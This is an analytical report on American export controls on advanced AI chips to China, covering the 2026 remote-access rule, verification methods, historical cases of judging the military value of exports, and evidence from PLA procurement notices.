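Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid most of this by renting computing capacity. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing such capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully buy restricted chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing who could not have imported them.

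BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers computing provided to those companies' foreign subsidiaries, and data centres that already have the chips and later take on such customers. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright.

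"Significant" means an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work as a single system. Dividing by the H200's TPP gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 95 standard servers. A January 2025 rule would have let buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, under an exception. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) described the exception as covering amounts that "do not present significant national security risks". BIS never enforced the rule and has formally withdrawn it. The two limits apply to different customers, so the lower one does not necessarily mean that officials have changed their minds about how much computing is dangerous.

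The new limit of 758 H200s would hinder frontier training. At 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, that many chips would need more than 50 years to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training run. But they could provide the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, and they could run many military applications. The chatbot for two million soldiers and staff was estimated earlier to need 250 chips, a third of the limit, and the PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s would need about 2 percent of it. These quantities would not trigger the new licence requirement, though other rules may forbid a particular provider from serving the PLA.

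Operators could also split the work between sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that they consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Ten unconnected data centres with 750 H200s each would apparently all stay below the limit. They would be a poor way to train one large model but would work well for running cyber agents against separate targets.

BIS justifies the controls by what advanced models could help an adversary do, including design weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Its examples show that these uses are possible, but they don't measure how much more a military would gain from rented American chips than from Chinese ones. BIS exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because it considers them less threatening. This distinction between workloads is sensible, but the same chip can run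 a recommendation system one week and train a language model the next, so a data-centre operator would have to monitor for the change.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter export rules.

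According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, a job BIS normally does itself. Disagreement within the government may explain this. The Treasury Secretary had said that Commerce was late to restrict sales to a suspected smuggler, and Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Officials can delay a control for diplomatic reasons, so the absence of a restriction is weak evidence that an item is militarily harmless.

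As of early December, the new rule is still in transition. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February to get a licence or stop. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. If so, the rule is affecting the rental market, but we cannot tell from the figure whether any of the lost computing would have served a military.

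### What officials can check after shipment

A licence officer can confirm a chip's specifications, search company registers, check names against the Entity List and ask intelligence agencies about a buyer. After the chips are exported, most of the information comes from the people who have them. IAPS argues that verifying end users and end uses in China is nearly impossible, because owners can quietly move the chips or let others use them remotely, and American exporters cannot make Chinese cloud companies screen their customers.

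Resellers make it harder to check who will use a chip. A manufacturer may sell it to a server builder, which sells to a distributor, which supplies a data centre that rents to a company acting for somebody else. Each party may know only its own customer, so an honest exporter can sign an accurate statement about its buyer without knowing who the final user is.

Officials can inspect a site after delivery, which BIS calls a post-shipment verification, and this can work well for finding missing hardware. If a data centre should have 1,000 servers and 50 are missing, an inspector who picks 50 entries at random from the inventory and looks for those servers has about a 93 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing. But the inspector needs permission to enter, genuine serial numbers and a reliable inventory. Even if every server is present, the inspector can't tell from that what the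 servers have been used to compute.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provided Chinese customers with computing on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, shows how slow the process can be. US officials suspect it of diverting advanced chips to China, though not specifically to the PLA. The Associated Press reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents visited its sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took over, and the case was still open in November 2026. That month, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

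Location verification could catch some diversion earlier. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply is less informative, because a busy network can delay a message even from a nearby chip. The method fails if someone extracts the key. A chip without an internet connection cannot reply, but a missing reply would still give officials a reason to inspect.

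In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for locating its chips, and some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips. Either measure would help much more against smuggling than against rented computing, because a military user in another country can still rent time on a chip that is where its licence says it should be.

### When a foreign substitute is available

American export law also has a formal way to argue that a control is useless because the other country can get the same thing elsewhere. Under BIS's *Part 768*, the Commerce Secretary can determine that an item has foreign availability. CustomsMobile's *§ 768.6* lists four criteria, all of which the evidence must meet:

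- The item is available in fact to the country concerned.
- It comes from a source outside the United States.
- The source can supply a sufficient quantity.
- Its quality is comparable.

The definition of a sufficient quantity is unusually close to a test of uplift. For a country subject to national-security controls, a sufficient quantity is enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would not contribute significantly to its military potential. An official applying this definition has to estimate the baseline, Y₀, and ask what the American item would add.

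A company or one of BIS's technical advisory committees can start a foreign availability assessment by submitting evidence. *§ 768.7 Procedures* requires BIS to publish a notice and request information from Defense, State and the intelligence agencies. BIS then conducts "an evidentiary analysis" (*§ 768.3 Foreign availability assessment*) and makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Commerce. Even if the Secretary agrees that a substitute exists, the President can keep the control on national-security grounds.

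CustomsMobile's examples of acceptable evidence include advertisements, sales receipts, contracts and statements from foreign officials. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 768—Evidence of Foreign Availability* states that no single example is usually enough to meet a criterion. This is sensible, because an advertisement can show that Huawei offers a chip but not that it can make enough of them. The Export Administration Act, the older law that Part 768 still cites, required the Secretary to accept an applicant's written claims if reasonable evidence supported them and reliable evidence did not contradict them. That standard excludes a bare assertion, such as Huang's remark that China had "plenty of computing power", but does not require proof beyond doubt.

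Nvidia probably could not use the Part 768 procedure for its most advanced chips. The procedure covers only items that BIS controls for national-security reasons, and the Federal Register (2025) lists 3A090.a, the entry covering those chips, under regional stability instead. Officials can still consider substitutes informally. The rules on supercomputers and chipmaking also allow case-by-case review where an uncontrolled foreign product performs the same function, but they do not set out the same four criteria.

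The legal baseline would also be lower than the real one in some cases. A smuggled H100 comes from an American source, so it would not count as foreign availability, but it belongs in the baseline for a decision on H200 licences.

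## Have past judgments of military uplift turned out right?

Officials and their critics judged the military value of civilian exports long before AI chips existed, and some of their judgments can now be checked against later evidence. Three cases come up often in American debates. Critics blamed American grinding machines for more accurate Soviet missiles, and Japanese and Norwegian milling machines for quieter Soviet submarines. In the 1990s the US government, by contrast, claimed that it could exempt many powerful computers from licensing with little harm to security. In each case the equipment had a plausible military use, but nobody published a convincing estimate of how much difference it made.

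### Ball-bearing grinders and Soviet missiles

A long-range missile steers itself partly with gyroscopes, spinning rotors that track which way the missile is pointing. Uneven rotor bearings make the gyroscope drift, so the missile lands further from its target. According to Invention & Technology's *Small Wonder*, the guidance systems of both airliners and intercontinental missiles depend on extremely precise ball bearings. A machine that grinds these bearings is therefore dual-use.

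In 1972, the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company, of Vermont, sold the Soviet Union grinders for making miniature bearings. WeaponsMan, a military blog, quotes a typical version of the accusation that the sale improved Soviet missiles. It says that the United States had refused to sell the technology in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union could not mass-produce miniature bearings, and that with Bryant's grinders the Soviets were "able to MIRV their missiles and increase their accuracy". A MIRVed missile carries several warheads and sends each to a separate target.

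The claim about MIRVs is doubtful. The Soviet Union was testing MIRVed missiles by August 1973, about a year after the sale. Such missiles take years to design, so Soviet engineers must have started before the grinders arrived and expected to get bearings from somewhere. A MIRVed missile also needs a final stage that can aim each warhead separately and a computer to control it, which bearing grinders don't provide. The grinders could still have helped Soviet factories make good bearings in large numbers for later missiles.

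The effect on accuracy depends on what was limiting it. If a missile's errors are independent of one another, they combine as follows:

total error = √(g² + a² + r²)

Here g is the error from the gyroscopes, a is the error from the accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and r is the error from everything else. Suppose each is 300 metres, making the total about 520 metres. Better bearings that halved the gyroscope error would cut the total to 450 metres, a reduction of only 13 percent. But if the gyroscopes caused 500 metres of error and the other two sources 100 metres each, the same improvement would cut the total from about 520 metres to about 290. These figures are invented, and an accuser would need the real ones to say how much the grinders improved accuracy.

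In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how both superpowers made their missiles accurate, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that accuracy took more than better technology. It also required laboratories, companies, military services and testing practices that worked together for years. If he is right, one purchase of grinders is unlikely to explain the improvement in Soviet missiles. The grinders could still have helped, because a programme with good designers and poor bearings might gain a lot from them.

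A stronger test would require comparing Soviet bearings from before and after the grinders arrived, and finding out what Soviet engineers could have used instead. At least one substitute existed in principle, since the gyroscopes in America's Minuteman missile spun on a film of gas rather than on ball bearings. Without such a test, the evidence supports the claims that the grinders were sold and had a plausible military use, but not the claim that the sale gave the Soviet Union accurate missiles.

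### Milling machines and quieter submarines

The Toshiba-Kongsberg case has much better evidence, at least about the sale. A submarine's propeller is noisy when bubbles form around its blades and collapse, a process called cavitation. Carefully shaped blades reduce the noise, and cutting them requires a machine that can move a tool along several axes at once. King's College London reports that Soviet agents bought such machines in the early 1980s through Tekmashimport, a trade organisation linked to the KGB.

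The Christian Science Monitor dates the Soviet request to 1980. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, wanted the $17 million contract, but the rules of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries and Japan coordinated controls on exports to communist states, forbade the sale. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian company, downgraded four large milling machines and described them to the Japanese authorities as "vertical boring and drilling machines". Kongsberg's employees then restored the machines to full capability in a Leningrad factory.

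The affair became public in 1987, and a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives the next year. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* explains that the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed, so the charges concerned parts and software the company supplied afterwards. The court therefore did not need to decide what the machines had done for Soviet submarines.

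American officials had fewer doubts. Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise* reports the Pentagon's claim that the sale had helped Soviet submarines avoid detection, and some members of Congress put the cost of restoring the American lead in anti-submarine warfare in the tens of billions of dollars. That estimate covers the whole loss of the lead, so it would measure the effect of the sale only if Soviet submarines would otherwise have stayed as noisy as before.

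Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before Toshiba's machines arrived. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, credits the Toshiba and Kongsberg equipment with the quiet Victor III class, which it dates to 1979. But the Soviet Union asked for the machines in 1980, and the Los Angeles Times dates the exports to 1983 and 1984, so Toshiba's machines cannot have cut the propellers of a submarine already at sea. The blog also mentions contracts from the late 1970s and 140 Kongsberg computers. Earlier equipment may therefore have reached Soviet factories, but that would not make Toshiba's machines responsible for the quiet Victor III.

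The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III* offers a different explanation, which is that John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, may have revealed how easily the US Navy could hear Soviet submarines. The evidence for this is not very strong either. The article says that some people in naval circles supposedly called the boats "Walker submarines", but the nickname is evidence only of what those people believed.

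The timing fits the later Akula class better. The National Interest's *Russia's Akula-Class Submarines Were Stealth Sharks (Thanks to Japan)* dates its launch to 1985, after the machines arrived, so the machines could have cut its propellers. Even if they did, the propeller is only one source of noise. Designers can also quieten the pumps, gears and turbines by mounting them on supports that absorb vibration.

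If a submarine's machinery and propeller are equally loud, making the propeller completely silent would halve the submarine's noise power. In open water, where sound spreads in all directions, this would shorten the distance at which an enemy could hear the submarine by about 29 percent. If the propeller makes 90 percent of the noise, as it might at high speed, the distance would fall by about 68 percent. These are upper limits, because no milling machine makes a propeller silent. The gain depends on how fast the submarine is going and how quiet the rest of it already is.

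The machines probably helped the Soviet navy make better propellers. The popular claim that they made Soviet submarines quiet is wrong about when the quieting began. The Pentagon made a narrower claim, but no one has published an estimate of what Soviet yards would have achieved without the machines.

### Supercomputers and the two-threshold method

In the 1990s the US government tried to make this kind of judgment more systematically by rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), much as it now rates AI chips by a single measure of processing power. Any computer above a set threshold counted as a supercomputer and needed special safeguards. The threshold rose from 195 Mtops in 1991 to 1,500 in 1994, and manufacturers complained that ordinary workstations were overtaking it.

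The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) from Stanford University. The study argued that controls on powerful computers make sense only if some important military problems require such computers, some hostile countries can use the results, and it is possible to control the computers. It turned these conditions into a comparison of two thresholds.

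Goodman and colleagues first estimated the lower bound, L, the level below which controls would fail. L is the performance of the best computer that a restricted country can build or the best Western computer that nobody can keep track of, whichever is higher. Computers are hard to track if they are small, dealers have sold thousands of them, and their owners can add processors without the manufacturer's help. They assumed that such a computer becomes uncontrollable about two years after it goes on sale.

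Next they asked American engineers and military users for the smallest computer that could do each job, and looked up its rating. This gives the minimum requirement, M. A licensing threshold, T, can deny a job to another country only if:

L ≤ T ≤ M

If L is higher than M, the other country can get a good enough computer anyway. The minimum matters because people often use a larger machine than they need. It can rise sharply with the quality of the result. A global weather forecast with a 120-kilometre grid needed only a workstation of about 200 Mtops, but a tactical forecast with a 45-kilometre grid needed more than 10,000 Mtops.

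Goodman and colleagues found that many military jobs, including the design of a basic nuclear weapon, needed less than 1,000 Mtops and were already beyond control. Among the jobs still above the lower bound, one group of research and development work, which included acoustic sensors, began at about 7,000 Mtops. A group of military operations, which included tactical weather forecasting, began at about 10,000. The room left for a useful threshold was the gap between the lower bound and these two figures.

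| Year | Lower bound (Mtops) | Room below the 7,000 group | Room below the 10,000 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 2,800 | 5,800 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 2,200 | 5,200 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | None | 2,400 |
| End of the decade | Over 16,000 | None | None |

A threshold of 7,000 Mtops was therefore sensible in 1995 and pointless for the first group by 1997. If the lower bound grew steadily from 7,600 to 16,000 by 2000, it would have passed 10,000 during 1998. A few jobs would have stayed above it for longer, such as processing the signals from a new towed sonar array in real time, which needed at least 120,000 Mtops.

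The Clinton administration adopted much of this in January 1996. Civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China and Russia, could now get computers of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence, while sales to military buyers needed one from 2,000 Mtops. The 7,000 figure follows from the method, but the 2,000 figure is far below the level at which Goodman and colleagues thought controls could work. Requiring a licence at that level could still stop an honest company from selling directly to a weapons laboratory, but it couldn't stop the laboratory from getting a similar computer elsewhere.

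Goodman, Wolcott and Homer applied the method again in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) and found controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Many military jobs used powerful computers, but it had become hard to find any that were extremely important, that a hostile country would probably attempt, and that controls could seriously delay.

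### What the auditors objected to

In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised the 1996 decision, objecting that Goodman and colleagues had no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. They had not calculated what tracking the computers would cost, and said only that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. Their two-year rule was also an assumption, and moving every lower bound in the table forward by a year would have left no room below the 7,000 group in 1996, just as the policy took effect.

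GAO's other, more serious objection was that the researchers had described only American uses of such computers, although the government had asked them to assess how countries of concern could use them. The researchers answered that the government did not collect the necessary data. The Defense Department had not done a threat assessment either, because nobody had asked it to. The policy was therefore based on decent estimates of what computers could do and how they spread, but on almost no information about what the buyers would gain.

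American users' needs may also be a poor guide to foreign users' needs. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that scientists with weak computers sometimes develop more efficient methods, which would lower M. A country without good test data or engineers might get nothing from a computer that meets the American minimum.

The Department of Energy finished a study of nuclear weapons in June 1998, two and a half years after the policy changed. According to GAO, the study found that how much a computer would help a country depended heavily on the test data the country already had. China would gain the most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of computers in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops after their tests in May 1998. Russia would gain less because it had already tested so many weapons. A new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal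 computers.

The Energy Department's reasoning is close to a proper assessment of uplift, because it compares what different users could do with the same tool. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that the 1996 policy left exporters to find out whether their customers were military, and that in 1997 several of them shipped computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without licences, including 17 to one laboratory. These sales were illegal and the buyers were highly sensitive, but by the Energy Department's reasoning the same computers might have helped a Chinese laboratory more.

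GAO also disputed the claim that computers above 2,000 Mtops were widely available. It found that American companies dominated the market, that Japan and Germany had similar controls, and that China's best confirmed machine reached only about 2,500 Mtops. These findings were good evidence against foreign availability in the legal sense, but they did not settle what a buyer in China could obtain, because the researchers were mostly worried about American computers that dealers resold or owners upgraded. GAO asked the government for cases of illegal upgrading and received no evidence of any, though officials rarely inspected the computers and would have had trouble finding such cases.

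### Clusters of ordinary processors

Much of this argument soon became obsolete. Engineers were connecting ordinary computers into clusters that shared a job, and by May 1999 they had built clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops from parts anyone could buy. In August 2000 the government raised the threshold for China and Russia to 28,000 Mtops. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective because a country could reach two and a half times the new threshold without importing any restricted machines. The fastest mass-market processor was by then rated at 3,000 to 4,000 Mtops, so seven to ten of them had a combined rating equal to the threshold.

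A cluster is less useful than its rating suggests, however. In a test that Goodman and colleagues described, 16 workstations, each rated at about 40 Mtops, ran a weather model together. Their combined rating was 640 Mtops, but they took four times as long as one 500-Mtops processor in a Cray supercomputer. They therefore performed like a 125-Mtops supercomputer, at about 20 percent of their combined rating. The workstations spent much of their time waiting for data from one another.

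At the same efficiency, a 70,000-Mtops cluster would forecast the weather about as well as a 14,000-Mtops supercomputer. 14,000 Mtops is half the August 2000 threshold but above the 10,000 Mtops that tactical forecasts needed. The estimate is rough because networks had improved since the test, but larger clusters lose more time to communication. For work that divides into independent parts, such as trying many possible keys to a code, a cluster would lose very little time this way.

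GAO's verdict was therefore right for many military jobs but too broad for others. A cluster could not fit in a surveillance aircraft, where space and power are limited and vibration can break connections. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, also told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. But the threshold could no longer do what the government wanted, because clusters had become a substitute that neither the foreign-availability test nor the rating of single machines would have revealed. Goodman and colleagues had foreseen this, and had deliberately left most clusters out of their lower bound because clusters were worse at tasks whose parts must exchange data often.

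GAO also complained that the President's report on the new threshold discussed only 22 of the 172 military uses that the 1998 Stanford study had listed at or below 28,000 Mtops, though the law required the report to cover them all. However, the study recorded the computers on which people had run each job, and many of the jobs could have run on smaller ones, so 172 is not the number of uses that the higher threshold made possible.

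### The manufacturers and their critics

Computer companies, which benefited from higher thresholds, supplied much of the evidence for these decisions. A GAO official testified at a Senate hearing in May 2000 that the government had based new thresholds on manufacturers' forecasts of their next processors, not on actual sales (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000).

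Those forecasts were sometimes right. Processors improved about as quickly as the industry said they would, and clusters spread faster than the government's rules allowed for. But a later threshold depended on a forecast that computers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available. IT World Canada reports that GAO found this had "not materialized". Only one of ten companies in GAO's survey had such a computer.

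The government did not check its own forecasts very strictly either. When announcing the 1998 study, the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran the controls, said that Goodman and colleagues had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 Mtops would be widely available by 1997. But they had estimated about 7,500 Mtops for 1997, and had considered 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops uncontrollable in 1995. The 2,000 Mtops figure was a much easier test, so passing it was little evidence of whether 7,000 Mtops had been the right threshold.

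At the hearing, Dan Hoydysh of the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group, argued that exports protected national security by paying for the research that kept American companies ahead. He added that four of the world's ten largest makers of servers were foreign. This foreign competition was less relevant to China than to the market in general, because two of the three Japanese competitors had told GAO in 1998 that they sold nothing to the group of countries that included China. That group bought only 5.5 percent of the powerful computers that American companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997. Stricter controls would therefore have caused little direct loss at first, though companies had reason to care about later growth.

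Gary Milhollin, who directed a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, argued for stricter controls on the grounds that the United States had always used its most powerful computers to design nuclear weapons, and other countries could be expected to do the same. His argument confuses what the leading country uses with what a weaker one needs. The Pentagon's evidence that powerful computers were vital to modern weapons had a similar bias, because it came partly from the Pentagon's own programme for buying them, and people who want a bigger computer have little reason to say that a small one would do. The same programme supplied Goodman and colleagues with data on about 700 uses.

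### What can be learned from three cases

The simplest check these cases suggest for newer claims, including those about Nvidia, is to compare dates. Equipment can only explain a capability that appeared after the equipment was delivered, installed and used to make something, so the Toshiba machines cannot explain the Victor III. Judgments also go out of date. Goodman and colleagues wanted a review at least every twelve months, and an estimate of what a chip adds to China's military should probably expire as quickly.

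The clusters show that the baseline should include whatever a buyer could assemble from uncontrolled parts. Finding out which figures came from an interested party, and whether anyone later checked them, is more useful than judging a claim by the motives of the people making it. Manufacturers were right about processors and wrong about 32-processor servers, and their critics were right that weapons laboratories would try to buy computers.

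Usually nobody has checked whether past judgments of military uplift were right. GAO recommended in 1998 that the Defense Department assess how countries of concern were using powerful computers, and two years later found that it had not done so. Officials could make such checks easier by writing down, when they approve or refuse a sale, what effect they expect and by what date. Some of the evidence would stay secret, but an inspector with access to it could still report how often these predictions came true.

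Three cases cannot show how often claims about uplift are wrong. Even if the cases had been chosen at random and all three claims had been exaggerated, the true share of exaggerated claims could plausibly be as low as 37 percent, because at that rate three in a row would still occur about one time in twenty. The cases are also not a random sample, since people remember the Toshiba affair because it was a scandal, while controls that worked leave much less to write about. Goodman and colleagues believed that Cold War controls on supercomputers had been very effective, and knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly bought and used one.

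## What do public records show about military use?

Most public evidence about AI in the PLA comes from procurement notices, in which a public buyer asks for bids or announces who won a contract. The notices are strong evidence that Chinese military units want American chips and Chinese language models, and reasonable evidence that some units have obtained them. They contain very little evidence about whether those units then did their work better.

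### From notices to data

Analysts start by copying notices from the purchasing sites of military units, governments and universities, preferably soon after publication, because some notices later disappear. They then pick out the relevant ones. Researchers at CSET used keyword searches and language models to do this in two studies of notices from 2023 and 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) draws on 2,857 announcements of AI-related contract awards. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals.

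Even an accurate filter can let in many irrelevant notices, because few military purchases involve AI. Suppose 2 percent of 200,000 notices are about AI, and a filter catches 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the rest. It will select 3,600 notices about AI and 1,960 others, so about 35 percent of the selected notices will be irrelevant. These figures are invented, but errors of this kind are why it matters that the CSET researchers also checked many notices by hand.

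The counts also depend on the definition of AI. Both studies include data-collection systems, virtual-reality equipment and smart manufacturing, so not all of the 9,000 AI-related requests are for AI models.

The analyst next translates the text and records the product, quantity, price and stated purpose. Probasco and colleagues translated with a language model and referred to the original Chinese when analysing individual requests. The analyst must also identify the buyer, which might be a regional unit, a laboratory or one department of a large university, and its parent organisation. Finally, the analyst must remove duplicates, since a failed tender and its repeat are two notices about one purchase.

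### From a request to an effect

Acquisition is the first step between a purchase and an effect on an opponent. It consists of a request, an award and a delivery, any of which can fail.

| Step | Typical evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A call for bids | Nobody bids, or the buyer cancels |
| Award | A notice naming the winner and the price | The supplier delivers late, delivers something else or never delivers |
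| Delivery | An acceptance certificate or a list of serial numbers | The equipment stands idle or goes to another department |
| Use | A technical paper, a usage log or testimony | The tool works no better than a substitute |
| Effect | A comparison of results with and without the tool | The opponent adapts |

Procurement notices rarely record what happens after a contract is awarded, and many requests never lead to an award. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) describes failed tenders for American AI technology at the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the PLA's Cyberspace Force. After the American export controls of 2022 and 2023, some of the institute's tenders failed, and it had to readvertise them in a different form.

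CSET's counts of 2,857 awards and 9,000 requests don't show what share of requests succeed. CSET did not match awards to requests, the award data lack the first four months of 2023, and the PLA may not publish every award.

### What PLA units ask for

McFaul and colleagues looked at who wins the contracts and found that eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership.

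Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 awards that included a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The total is roughly a thousandth of China's military spending over the two years.

The requests reveal more about what the PLA hopes to do. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software to forecast unrest from news and social media, tools to detect American ships and submarines, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, and none of the requests was for a major weapon. A specification like the one for 80 aircraft is an ambition, which suppliers may be unable to meet.

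In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick reported on PLA requests that name specific language models. One unit wanted a system based on a DeepSeek model to translate documents, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". These requests are better evidence of intended use than an order for chips, because they specify the task. They also support the argument that the PLA benefits from whatever commercial laboratories build, including what they build with American chips.

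Other requests were for the chips themselves. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 wanted them for research on electromagnetic and infrared characterisation, using a DeepSeek model and Alibaba's Qwen. Such research concerns how objects appear to radar and heat sensors, which matters for both hiding and recognising aircraft. The published description does not make clear what the language models would contribute. They might write simulation code or search the technical literature.

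In July 2024, a PLA unit asked to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A core is one of the processing units inside an ordinary processor. Nine servers with 128 cores each provide about 10 million core-hours in a year. The amount of Nvidia computing is not clear from the description.

McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from their data. They still conclude that greater access to American computing will probably strengthen Chinese military AI. This is plausible, but it depends on extra chips producing better models and on better models producing better military systems, and the notices are not evidence for either.

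A larger collection came out that June. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announced an analysis of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name an AI chip or similar processor by model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Each record counts once, whether it covers a single server or a whole data centre. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 computers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The announcement does not give the number of AI chips in the cluster.

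The New York Times notes that the records in the WireScreen study document agreements to supply chips but not their final delivery, and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* likewise says they do not indicate whether controlled items reached the military. John Costello, who wrote the study, therefore overstated the evidence when he told the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. WireScreen also sells data on Chinese companies, so striking findings help advertise its product. Still, it would be surprising if every award had fallen through, and demand from so many branches of the PLA is hard to dispute.

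One of the WireScreen records is unusually specific because the buyer named both the chip and the program it had to run. In January 2024, a Beijing division of the Cyberspace Force sought four servers with A100 chips that could support hashcat, a program that recovers passwords by trying huge numbers of guesses. The unit may have wanted to break into accounts, which Costello thinks likely, or to test its own side's passwords. But hashcat also runs on graphics cards made for video games, and the guessing can easily be split among many weaker processors. So although the record is good evidence of a military purpose, it does little to show that the purpose depended on restricted chips.

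Many of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, which fits Nvidia's argument that the PLA would rather not depend on an American supplier. But a unit that asks for a restricted foreign chip despite pressure to buy Chinese presumably expects to gain something. It may expect better performance, or it may just have software written for Nvidia chips and no time to rewrite it. Both would benefit the buyer, but saving some programmers a few months of work is very different from making a missile more accurate.

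To judge how much the PLA relies on Nvidia, an analyst would need to know what share of the PLA's AI chips Nvidia makes. The analyst cannot find this share by searching for Nvidia's product names, because such a search leaves out orders for Huawei's chips and orders that specify only a speed or a task. About 86 percent of WireScreen's records name no chip model.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) in November. According to *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, the commission found that the PLA was seeking advanced Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons and that Chinese chips still trailed American ones. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, quotes the commission as saying that the chips "underpin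 its intelligentization drive", meaning China's effort to bring AI into every part of its armed forces. The finding concerns demand for the chips and their general purpose. It may also draw on some of the same notices as CSET and WireScreen, in which case the three sources are not fully independent evidence.

### What the notices leave out

The PLA publishes these notices partly to attract companies that have not worked with it before, so the notices probably over-represent small experiments and work that a newcomer could do. Neither CSET study includes classified purchases, and McFaul and colleagues say their data almost certainly understate how much AI the Chinese defence sector buys.

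Public records omit secret contracts, so they could understate or overstate the American share of the chips China's military uses. Secret projects might use more American chips because their budgets are larger and their needs more demanding, or fewer because security officers are more likely to insist on Chinese equipment. Nobody can tell which without access to the secret contracts.

Probasco and colleagues give no references to individual requests, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online. They invite readers to contact them about sources, but an outsider can't easily check whether a quotation is typical of the document it comes from.

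Gaps can also create false trends. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They call this a 16 percent increase, although their counts give 20 percent. If 15 percent of the 2023 notices had disappeared before anyone copied them, and none of the 2024 notices had, the true increase would be only about 2 percent. A change in what the PLA chooses to publish could have a similar effect. The total value of the awards also rose, by 12.5 percent, which is slightly reassuring, but that figure comes from the same notices.

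### Military units and universities with military ties

Many of the best-documented purchases come from universities, and their links with the PLA vary a great deal.

| Buyer | Recorded request or purchase | Link with the military |
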